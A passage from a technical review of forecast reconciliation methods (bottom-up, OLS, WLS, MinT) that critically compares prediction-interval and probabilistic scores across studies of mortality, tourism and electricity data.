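Christoffersen's joint test rejects the intervals only at five years, where the statistic exceeds 5.99. Failure to reject does not show that coverage is correct, and all ten figures are below 80%. Shang and Smith nevertheless took the test results as strong evidence of "good coverage properties".

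It is also unclear what the test measured. There is only one forecast ten years ahead, so that horizon has no consecutive periods to compare. The sequence of hits and misses must run across the series instead, so the result depends on the order in which the series are listed. If the 270 outcomes at one year ahead were independent, 71% coverage would give a statistic of about 12 for coverage alone, more than the published 5.73 for both parts of the test.

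The outcomes are not independent, since 11 of the series are sums of the others, so a value of 12 would overstate the evidence. The ten coverage figures also share outcomes, so they are not ten separate failures. Even so, average coverage of 71% is a large shortfall in the direction Chatfield warned about, and the intervals were probably too narrow.

The pooled figures don't show which levels had low coverage. If the 16 bottom-level series had 80% coverage one year ahead, the 11 aggregates must have had only about 58%, which would suggest that the shortfall came from omitting the correlation between series. If coverage was 71% at every level, the bottom-level models' intervals were already too narrow.

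### A summing matrix for rates

Deaths can be summed across regions, but the national infant mortality rate is an average of the regional rates, weighted by the number of infants at risk in each region. Shang (2016; journal version 2017) therefore replaced the 1s in the upper rows of the summing matrix S with population shares in *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels*.

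For example, suppose region A has 60% of a country's infants and a rate of 5 deaths per 1,000, and region B has 40% and a rate of 10. The national row of S is then 0.6 and 0.4, and the national rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. If B's share rises to 50%, the national rate rises to 7.5 even though neither regional rate has changed. The forecaster doesn't know the future shares, so has to forecast S too. Shang forecast the number at risk in each series with an ARIMA model of its logarithm.

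Using shares also changes the OLS weights. Suppose all 16 bottom-level groups in the Australian data were the same size. OLS would then combine four forecasts of the national figure, one from each level, with these weights:

| Source of the national forecast | Weight for deaths | Weight for rates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct national forecast | 59% | 4% |
| Two sexes | 30% | 7% |
| Eight states | 7% | 30% |
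| 16 groups by sex and state | 4% | 59% |

The order reverses because OLS changes the base forecasts as little as possible. Raising the national number of deaths by 16 takes only one extra death in each group, so OLS can stay close to the direct national forecast with only small changes to the group forecasts. Raising the national rate by one point, however, means raising every group's rate by one point. The OLS forecast of the national rate is therefore the plain average of all 27 forecasts, only one of which is the direct national forecast. Unequal state sizes change the weights, but if each state has equal numbers of boys and girls, the direct forecast's weight cannot exceed 17%.

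OLS usually leaves the national forecast close to its base value when the data are counts, but for rates it should give a national forecast much closer to the bottom-up one. A finding about OLS from one kind of data may therefore not apply to the other.

### Intervals for Australian infant mortality rates

Shang fitted ARIMA models to data from 1933 to 1983 and forecast up to 20 years ahead, adding a year at a time as before. The 80% intervals came from a procedure with two layers of simulation:

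1. Create 100 alternative histories of every series with the maximum entropy bootstrap, which Vinod proposed in 2004. It draws new values from a distribution spread around the observed ones, then puts them in the original rank order, so the highest value still falls in the same year.
2. Choose and fit a new ARIMA model for each alternative history. This allows for the chance that the original data led to the wrong model.
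3. Simulate 100 futures from each fitted model, simulate the numbers at risk separately, and reconcile the results with the simulated S.
4. Take the 10% and 90% quantiles of the futures for each history, then average each endpoint over the 100 histories.

Averaging the intervals in the last step removes much of the uncertainty that the first two steps were meant to add. If one history leads to an interval from 90 to 100 and another to an interval from 110 to 120, the average interval runs from 100 to 110. It is no wider than either, even though the two do not overlap. If the centres vary across histories as much as the futures vary within each one, and the errors are normal, an averaged 80% interval covers only about 64% of outcomes. Pooling all 10,000 futures before taking the quantiles would avoid this.

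Wickramasuriya's objection that Shang resampled each series independently is only partly right. Shang used a version of the bootstrap designed for panels of related series and states that it reproduces the correlation between them. Keeping the rank order preserves much of that correlation in the alternative histories, although in data with a long common decline, much of the correlation comes from the shared trend. But Shang simulates the futures from separate ARIMA models and describes no step that would make the random shocks correlated across series. The objection therefore still applies to the simulated futures, which determine the width of the intervals.

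The table shows mean interval scores, multiplied by 100, averaged over the 20 horizons. For the last two columns, Shang replaced the forecast shares with the actual shares.

| Level | Base | Bottom-up | OLS | Bottom-up, true shares | OLS, true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Sex | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| State | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.70 |
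| Sex and state | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.37 |

The base intervals were best at the top three levels, by a wide margin at the national level, and OLS was best at the bottom level. Shang suggests that errors in forecasting S may explain the poor results for the reconciled intervals, but this can be only part of the explanation, because using the true shares closes about a third of the national gap between bottom-up and the base intervals and makes the state scores worse.

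Bias was the larger problem for bottom-up. Its national forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.119 (also multiplied by 100), compared with 0.069 for the direct national forecasts. The bottom-up forecasts were too high by 0.111 on average, so nearly all of their error was in one direction. From ten years ahead onwards, practically every one was too high. When an outcome falls outside an 80% interval, the score adds a penalty of ten times its distance from the interval, so a persistent bias of this size can easily dominate the score.

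Bias can't explain the OLS result. OLS had the most accurate national point forecasts of the three methods, with a mean absolute error of 0.059, yet its interval score was more than three times that of the base forecasts. In the single forecast 20 years ahead, the OLS point forecast with the true shares missed by only 0.0025, but its interval scored 0.98. Unless the interval excluded its own point forecast, the penalty for missing the actual value was at most 0.025, so the interval was at least 0.95 wide. The base interval at that horizon scored 0.25, so it was at most 0.25 wide.

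Either way, the simulated futures did not match the point forecasts they were supposed to surround, so the national OLS score reflects this simulation more than the OLS weights.

Shang also tested WLS, which had the smallest point forecast errors averaged over all levels. Shang left WLS intervals to later research because the uncertainty in the estimated error variances is difficult to measure.

### Death rates by age in Japan

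Shang and Hyndman extended the comparison to 168 Japanese series from 1975 to 2013. Each yearly observation is a curve of death rates at 101 ages, with everyone aged 100 or over in the last group. They smoothed the curves across ages, then used principal component analysis to describe each series as an average curve plus a few patterns of change that account for 90% of the variation. They forecast each pattern's yearly scores with an ARIMA model and used the forecast scores to calculate future curves.

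The summing matrix again contains population shares, with a separate matrix for each age. Shang and Hyndman forecast every share with its own ARIMA model and do not describe a step that makes the shares sum to one. If the 94 shares in the national row summed to 1.02, the national forecast would be about 2% too high even with perfect forecasts for every prefecture.

Their intervals use past forecast errors:

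1. Fit the principal components to all the available data, and use them to make forecasts for past years.
2. Collect the errors and resample them to get a lower and an upper bound at each age.
3. Multiply the bounds by a factor chosen so that 80% of the past errors fall inside them.
4. Add the bounds to the new forecast.

The third step corrects the width only for past errors, which are probably too small because the components already reflect the years being forecast. There are also few of them. Shang and Hyndman's only ten-year-ahead test forecast starts from 29 years of data, which provide at most 19 past errors, and these overlap heavily.

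They tested forecasts one to ten years ahead for 2004 to 2013. The table gives the mean interval scores, multiplied by 100, from their September 2016 preprint:

| Level | Number of series | Base | Bottom-up | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| Sex | 2 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Region | 8 | unreliable | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Sex and region | 16 | unreliable | 1.39 | 1.62 |
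| Prefecture | 47 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Sex and prefecture | 94 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.14 |

The preprint gives base scores of 1.55 and 2.21 for the two regional levels, which match the prefecture scores at every horizon. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, because the point errors of the same base forecasts differ between regions and prefectures.

It is also unclear which combination weights were used. The preprint first gives the WLS formula but then computes the reconciled forecasts with the OLS formula, and its conclusion mentions only OLS.

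Shang and Hyndman recommend bottom-up because it had the best intervals overall. That depends on the regional scores and on how much weight each level gets:

| Average | Base | Bottom-up | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six levels, equal weight | unreliable | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| All 168 series, equal weight | unreliable | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| Four levels without regions, equal weight | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
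| 144 series without regions, equal weight | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.87 |

Bottom-up clearly beats combination when each level has equal weight, but combination is slightly ahead when each series has equal weight, because 141 of the 168 series are at the two prefecture levels. Excluding the two regional levels, the base intervals have the best average over the other four levels. Bottom-up would beat the base intervals over all six levels only if the correct base scores for the two regional levels, taken together, were more than 12% worse than the bottom-up scores.

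The abstract of Shang and Hyndman's 2017 journal article still reports that the grouped methods improve accuracy averaged over the levels. For prediction intervals, the preprint's scores support that claim only if the true regional scores are poor enough.

### Later studies of the Japanese data

Shang (2019), in *Dynamic principal component regression for forecasting functional time series*, repeated the comparison on the same 168 series with data up to 2016. Ordinary principal components use only the variation within each year's curves. The dynamic version also uses the covariances between different years, which matter when one year's death rates help to predict the next year's. Shang calculated interval scores for forecasts 1 to 15 years ahead and stated that the combination used OLS weights.

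In this study, Shang forecast the population shares differently, using an ARIMA model only for newborns and assuming that the number of people aged 41 next year, for example, equals the number aged 40 this year. Shang acknowledges that this assumption ignores migration. Taken literally, it also ignores deaths. Deaths don't change the shares if every group loses the same proportion, but at older ages men die at higher rates than women, so the assumption would overstate men's share of the population.

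The base intervals again had the best scores for the country, and OLS had the best scores for the prefectures but not the regions. Shang recommended OLS for intervals on these data, whereas the earlier study recommended bottom-up. The two methods compared similarly in both studies, with combination better for prefectures and bottom-up better at higher levels, so the recommendation changed mainly because Shang focused more on the prefectures.

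The 2019 study is also relevant to the misprinted scores. In it, Shang found that the reconciled intervals were more accurate than the base intervals for prefectures but not for regions. If the same was true of the earlier data, the correct base scores for regions would be better than the bottom-up scores, and the base intervals would have the best average over the six levels. This is only an indication, because the studies used different years and models.

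Dynamic components generally improved the reconciled intervals, especially at short horizons, but did not always improve the base intervals. Shang attributes this to the interval procedure, which adjusts the width to each model's past errors and so offsets much of the difference between the models.

*Is the group structure important in grouped functional time series?* (2021) uses the same Japanese data to compare two ways of grouping the series, again with point and interval forecasts up to 15 years ahead. Its method models several series jointly, which deals more directly with the dependence between them that separate models leave out.

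### Why bottom-up did well but national intervals suffered

Shang and Smith attribute the good point forecasts of both bottom-up and OLS to strong trends, "even at the bottom level". Suppose a group has 100 infant deaths a year and the rate falls by 3% annually, which adds up to a 60% decline over 30 years. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the yearly number, so the decline is easy to detect. In a group with four deaths a year, the standard deviation is 50% of the yearly number, and the same decline is much harder to detect. This fits Shang's finding that OLS changed the Australian forecasts most in the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, two of the smallest populations.

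In the Japanese study, smoothing across ages also removed noise before forecasting. A prefecture may have few deaths at age 37, but its rates at neighbouring ages help estimate the curve. This left less noise in the bottom-level series for the upper-level forecasts to correct.

Averaged over the ten horizons, the bottom-up national point forecasts for Japan had a root mean squared error a third lower than that of the direct national forecasts. However, the bottom-up national intervals scored worse than the direct ones, probably because of their width.

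If Shang and Hyndman reconciled quantiles, as Panagiotelis and colleagues describe, each national endpoint under bottom-up summation is a weighted average of the prefecture endpoints. If the 94 groups by sex and prefecture were equally large and had normal errors with equal variance and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, averaging the endpoints would make the national interval 1.8 times as wide as the correct one. It would cover 98% of outcomes instead of 80%, and its expected interval score would be about a third worse.

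The scores at different horizons are consistent with this. One year ahead, the bottom-up national interval scored 0.86 and the base interval 0.52. Ten years ahead, bottom-up was slightly better, at 1.38 compared with 1.44. An interval that is too wide is a greater disadvantage at short horizons, when errors are small, than at long ones, when the direct forecasts have drifted away from the outcomes. Coverage for each level would settle the question, but none of these comparisons of the Australian and Japanese rates includes it.

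## Simulations, tourism and electricity

In the mortality studies, the effect of the combination weights is hard to separate from the effect of how the researchers built their intervals. Simulations make this easier, because the researcher knows how the data arose and can repeat the experiment many times. The later studies of tourism and electricity also apply the weights to whole distributions, as the theory requires, but most of them report energy scores or continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) instead of interval scores.

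### Simulated hierarchies of 7 and 43 series

Wickramasuriya used simulations to check the theorem that minimum-trace (MinT) weights minimise the expected log score of normal forecasts. The smaller hierarchy had a total, two states and four regions. Each region's value depended on the previous values of both regions in its state, plus a normal error. The correlation between the two regions' errors ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. The base forecasts came from ARMA models, which use only a series' own past values and errors. They could not use one region's past to forecast the other, which left room to improve on bottom-up.

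Wickramasuriya repeated each experiment 1,000 times, fitting the models to 100 or 500 observations and forecasting one period ahead. MinT had the best joint scores at both sample sizes. The results for individual series were mixed with 100 observations. No method was best for every series at every correlation, and MinT with the sample covariance matrix was sometimes worse than OLS. In those cases, MinT with a shrunk matrix, which reduces the estimated correlations, beat OLS. With 500 observations, MinT beat the other methods. The interval scores led to similar conclusions.

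The larger hierarchy had 36 regions, six in each of six states, which makes 43 series with the state totals and the overall total. The table gives the percentage change in the energy score relative to bottom-up with the sample covariance matrix, so negative numbers are improvements. All the methods in the table use shrunk covariance matrices. In the first three columns, no errors are negatively correlated.

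| Method | 100 observations | 300 observations | 500 observations | 500 observations, mixed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Bottom-up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OLS | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| WLS | −5.3 | −4.7 | −5.0 | −3.6 |
| MinT | −7.5 | −8.4 | −9.5 | −6.6 |

OLS gained little because its weights are fixed. In this hierarchy, 84% of its national forecast comes from the direct national forecast, 14% from the state forecasts and 2% from the regional ones. The unadjusted forecasts were slightly worse than bottom-up when the correlations were positive, so staying close to them had little benefit.

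MinT's advantage grew as more data became available to estimate the error covariances. MinT improved the forecast distributions about as much as the point forecasts. In Wickramasuriya's earlier study of the same design, it reduced mean squared error by 17.3%, which implies errors about 9% smaller. Here, its energy score with 100 observations was also about 9% better than that of the base forecasts.

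The log score was much more sensitive to the covariance estimate. With 100 observations, MinT with the sample covariance matrix scored 2.4% worse than bottom-up with the same matrix. Shrinking the matrix improved bottom-up by 5.2%, and then switching to the MinT weights added only about one percentage point.

With 100 observations, no method was best for every series in the larger hierarchy. With 500, MinT was best for most series and better than OLS for almost all of them.

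### Monthly tourism in Australia

Wickramasuriya then applied the same methods to monthly visitor nights in Australia, its seven states and 77 regions from January 1998 to December 2019. Each forecast was for one month ahead and used the previous 120 months, leaving 144 test months. The table again shows percentage changes relative to bottom-up with the sample covariance matrix. The distributions use shrunk matrices.

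| Method | Energy score, ARIMA | Energy score, exponential smoothing | Variogram score, ARIMA | National squared error, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | −10.3 | −9.8 | −3.6 | −29.9 |
| Bottom-up | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| OLS | −11.2 | −10.3 | −3.9 | −30.8 |
| WLS | −5.7 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −20.2 |
| MinT | −7.0 | −4.9 | −4.8 | −23.2 |

OLS had the best energy score with both families of models, and even the unadjusted forecasts beat MinT on that score. MinT had the best variogram score, which is more sensitive to correlations. When the coherent methods used shrunk matrices, their log scores were within half a percentage point of one another.

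Shrinkage made the bottom-up energy score slightly worse, perhaps because shrinking positive covariances between regions made the national distribution too narrow. With ARIMA models, OLS was 12.7% better and MinT 8.6% better than bottom-up using the same shrunk matrix.

Wickramasuriya also plotted interval scores for each series. OLS did particularly well for the country and almost all the states, but poorly for a few regions. Its adjustments can be too large for small regions. MinT and WLS improved only a few of the upper-level series, but avoided large losses at the bottom level.

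There were no significance tests, and the national result comes from a single series. Still, OLS beat MinT on the energy score by similar margins with both families of base models.

### Why OLS could beat MinT

MinT's theoretical advantage over OLS depends on knowing the error covariance matrix W. Wickramasuriya attributes the reversal of this advantage to the difficulty of estimating W for so many series.

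The fixed OLS weights also happened to suit these data. With this arrangement of regions and states, OLS gives the direct national forecast 86% of the weight in the combined national forecast, and the states most of the rest. The direct forecast's squared error was 29.9% lower than that of the regional sum, so OLS did well by staying close to the direct forecast. MinT gave more weight to the regions.

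The results with exponential smoothing suggest that shrinkage was part of the problem. Relative to bottom-up, MinT reduced the national squared error by 25.7% with the sample matrix and 18.0% with the shrunk matrix, while WLS reduced it by 15.8%. For the regions, the sample matrix increased squared error by 4.0%, but the shrunk matrix reduced it by 2.5%. Shrinkage protected the regional forecasts from noisy weights, but it also moved MinT towards WLS, which gave the direct national forecast too little weight.

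This can't be the whole explanation, because with ARIMA models the two matrices gave almost the same national accuracy and OLS still beat both. Another possibility is bias that appears only in new forecasts. Both matrices came from errors on the data used to fit the models, which would not show such a bias. Small regional biases could then add up in the national sum without MinT giving that sum less weight.

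### Weights learned from the energy score

Panagiotelis and colleagues compared bottom-up, OLS and MinT against weights chosen to minimise the energy score on past forecasts. In their simulations of seven series, they fitted ARIMA models to 500 observations and evaluated 500 test forecasts. To imitate data in which the detailed series are harder to forecast, they added noise to the regions so that it cancelled out in the total.

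The noise makes this a hard test for bottom-up. The new shocks to the total have a variance of 30.4 in each period, while those to a single region have a variance between 35.5 and 38.5. In real data, the national error is usually much larger in absolute terms than any single region's. Dependence between regions is also unusually important here, because drawing the regions independently would make the bottom-up distribution of the total about 2.2 times too wide, even with the right variance for every region.

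The electricity data were 23 daily series of Australian generation by source, including coal, gas, wind and solar, from June 2019 to June 2020. Batteries and pumped hydro use electricity as well as supplying it, so some entries in the summing matrix are −1. The base forecasts came from small neural networks that used data from up to 28 previous days. Panagiotelis and colleagues fitted each network to 140 days of data and tested the methods on 170 one-day-ahead forecasts.

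The table shows average ranks by energy score, where 1 is best. The simulation with normal errors included eight methods, and the electricity study included seven. The table omits the eighth method, which used weights optimised for the variogram score.

| Method | Simulation, independent normal draws | Simulation, joint normal draws | Electricity, independent normal draws | Electricity, residuals from the same date |
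|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 3.75 | 4.03 | 4.54 | 3.42 |
| Bottom-up | 4.58 | 4.21 | 4.25 | 2.95 |
| OLS | 3.22 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| MinT | 2.87 | 3.06 | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| Score-optimised weights | 2.99 | 3.27 | 1.19 | 3.38 |
| Copula method with MinT means | 7.21 | 7.23 | 6.34 | 6.39 |
| Ranked draws | 7.79 | 7.77 | 6.66 | 6.15 |

In the simulation, OLS, MinT and the optimised weights were all significantly better than bottom-up and the base forecasts. The optimised weights had the lowest mean energy score when the base draws were independent, and MinT had the lowest when they were joint. Results were similar with skewed errors. Optimising the weights for the variogram score instead of the energy score made little difference to the energy score.

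For electricity, the optimised weights were clearly best when the base draws were independent and normal. The actual errors were neither independent nor normal, and freely optimised weights can correct for some of the missing dependence. Drawing residuals from the same date already included that dependence. OLS then ranked first by a statistically significant margin, and bottom-up had the second-best average rank, ahead of MinT. The optimised weights no longer differed significantly in performance from the base forecasts.

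The amount of data probably explains much of this, because the method had far fewer past dates per weight for electricity than in the simulation. Panagiotelis and colleagues suggest penalising large weights or stopping the search early. Until someone tests those changes, the results support using optimised weights mainly to correct badly misspecified base distributions, and a forecaster who can draw past residuals jointly may not need them.

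The copula method, which had worked well for household electricity, was significantly worse than the base forecasts on the electricity generation data. It had the best variogram score in the simulation with normal errors, despite a poor energy score, but not in any other simulation.

### Ranked draws for wind power and electric load

"Ranked draws", in the last row of the table, is the best method from Jeon and co-authors' 2019 study of wind power and electric load. Ranking assumes that all the series rise and fall together.

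That assumption suits some data better than others. Nugteren and colleagues note that Jeon and co-authors worked with a temporal hierarchy. Values of wind power or of electricity demand in neighbouring periods tend to rise and fall together, so ranking may be a reasonable approximation. In Panagiotelis and colleagues' simulation, however, the shocks to two regions in the same state have a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6, so ranking would make the distribution of the total roughly three times too wide.

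The weights were also a poor match for the simulation. They are based on the assumption that a series' error variance grows with the square of the number of regions it contains, so the direct forecast of the total gets a weight of only 14%, compared with 57% under OLS. When Panagiotelis and colleagues used the same weights without ranking, OLS still mostly did better. The poor result for ranked draws therefore doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, and it is weak evidence of how the method performs on wind power.

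### Adding sums over time

A forecaster may need monthly forecasts to agree with yearly ones and regional forecasts to agree with national ones. In *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023) combined forecasts across series and over time at once. They compared this with a partly bottom-up method, which combines forecasts across series at the highest frequency and then sums them over time.

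The first data set had 95 quarterly series from the Australian national accounts, with forecasts from 91 starting dates. GDP is both a sum of incomes and a sum of expenditures, so there is no single bottom level and ordinary bottom-up summation is not possible. The second data set had 525 monthly tourism series for 1998 to 2016, 304 of them at the bottom level, with forecasts from 85 starting dates.

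The next table gives scores relative to base forecasts drawn from past residuals, averaged over all time scales. Values below 1 are improvements. All methods in the table use draws from a normal distribution. "Partial MinT" allows for correlations between series but treats errors at different times as uncorrelated.

| Method | GDP, CRPS | GDP, energy score | Tourism, CRPS | Tourism, energy score |
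|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.951 |
| MinT across series, then summed over time | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.879 |
| WLS across series, then summed over time | 0.898 | 0.860 | not in the main comparison | not in the main comparison |
| WLS across series and time at once | 0.895 | 0.864 | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| Partial MinT across series and time at once | 0.930 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.891 |

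For GDP, combining the quarterly forecasts with WLS and summing them was almost as good as combining everything at once. The choice of covariance matrix mattered more. MinT across series had no advantage over the base forecasts, while WLS, which ignores correlations, was about 8% better on CRPS. The models had between 40 and 130 quarters of data, which is very little for estimating the correlations among 95 series.

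Most of the gain for GDP was in the yearly forecasts. WLS across series and time reduced their CRPS from 0.981 to 0.830, and that of the quarterly forecasts from 0.971 to 0.954.

For tourism, partial MinT had the best CRPS, and its lead was statistically significant for monthly forecasts. The partly bottom-up method had a slightly better energy score. Another version, which estimated only the errors of the bottom-level series and summed them to get the rest, had the best energy score, 0.860, but its CRPS of 1.019 was worse than that of the base forecasts. The two scores can rank methods differently because the large totals dominate the energy score but not the average CRPS.

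The partly bottom-up method was also sensitive to how the forecasters made the draws. When they drew from past residuals instead of a normal distribution, its CRPS for yearly tourism was 16% worse than that of the base forecasts. Residuals gave weaker results in general, which Girolimetto and colleagues attribute to the small number available.

One simulation used two half-yearly series, their sum, and the yearly totals. Each bottom-level series depended only on its own past, and the models had 1,000 observations. Over 500 repetitions, ordinary bottom-up reduced the average CRPS by 9.9% relative to the base forecasts, compared with 9.0% for partial MinT and 7.8% for WLS. Applying MinT across the two series before summing over time came within 0.1 percentage points of the bottom-up result.

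Theory predicts this result, because the half-yearly models already used nearly all the relevant information. Girolimetto and colleagues likewise attribute it to the good quality of the half-yearly forecasts.

### Coverage in a 2026 tourism study

Nugteren and colleagues' 2026 study compares base forecasts, MinT and a hierarchical Bayesian method. It doesn't test bottom-up or OLS, but it reports coverage by level, which most of the other studies leave out.

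The Bayesian method pools information across related series about how quickly their levels and seasonal patterns change. It can also penalise gaps between levels of the hierarchy during fitting, and give extra weight to a chosen level of the hierarchy. Nugteren and colleagues tested it on a simulated hierarchy of seven series and on monthly tourism by region and purpose of travel, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals before and after MinT.

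| Data and level | Separate Bayesian models | After MinT | Hierarchical Bayes | After MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, total | 98.0% | 80.5% | 97.2% | 79.4% |
| Simulation, bottom level | 97.8% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Tourism, Australia | 94.7% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Tourism, regions | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

MinT reduced the root mean squared error of the national tourism forecasts by 1.9% with the separate models and 1.3% with hierarchical Bayes. The national CRPS fell only from 1,037 to 1,034 with the separate models and rose from 1,030 to 1,054 with hierarchical Bayes. Although the point forecasts improved, the intervals became too narrow for the forecast distributions to improve much.

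Much of the coverage was probably lost because the tourism models gave every series its own independent error. The total lost the most coverage, as in the earlier example with independent draws. These results therefore don't show how MinT would perform with joint draws.

The Bayesian version that gave extra weight to the national series had the best national CRPS, 1,010, although its 95% intervals covered only 90.0% of outcomes. For the regions, nearly all the Bayesian versions had a CRPS between 20.9 and 21.1. The Bayesian forecasts are only approximately coherent unless the forecaster also applies MinT.

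Bertani and colleagues' 2025 study, described earlier, does include bottom-up summation, and its results suggest that better regional models can matter more than the choice of combination weights.

### Results by study

Girolimetto and colleagues average their scores over the levels of the hierarchy, so for their studies, "top" in this table means yearly totals and "bottom" means the shortest periods.

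| Study | Data | Series | Score | Best at the top | Best at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and Hyndman | Japanese death rates | 168 | Interval score | Base forecasts, then bottom-up | Combination, narrowly |
| Ben Taieb and colleagues | British household electricity | 1,633 | CRPS | Copula method with MinT means, ahead of base and plain bottom-up | Base forecasts, narrowly ahead of the copula method |
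| Panagiotelis and colleagues | Simulation | 7 | Energy score | OLS, MinT and optimised weights similar overall | Not reported separately |
| Panagiotelis and colleagues | Australian electricity generation | 23 | Energy score | OLS overall; optimised weights with independent normal draws | Not reported separately |
| Wickramasuriya | Simulation, 500 observations | 43 | Interval score | MinT for most series | MinT for most series |
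| Wickramasuriya | Australian tourism | 85 | Interval score | OLS | No clear winner; OLS poor for a few regions |
| Girolimetto and colleagues | Simulation | 3 | CRPS | Bottom-up, with or without MinT across series | Bottom-up, with or without MinT across series |
| Girolimetto and colleagues | Australian GDP | 95 | CRPS | WLS across series and time | WLS across series and time |
| Girolimetto and colleagues | Australian tourism | 525 | CRPS | Partial MinT across series and time | Partial MinT across series and time |
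| Bertani and colleagues | Australian tourism | 308 at the bottom level | Energy score | Joint bottom-up model | Joint bottom-up model |
| Nugteren and colleagues | Australian tourism; no bottom-up or OLS | 445 | CRPS | Hierarchical Bayes weighted towards the total | Hierarchical Bayes with a penalty on gaps, narrowly |
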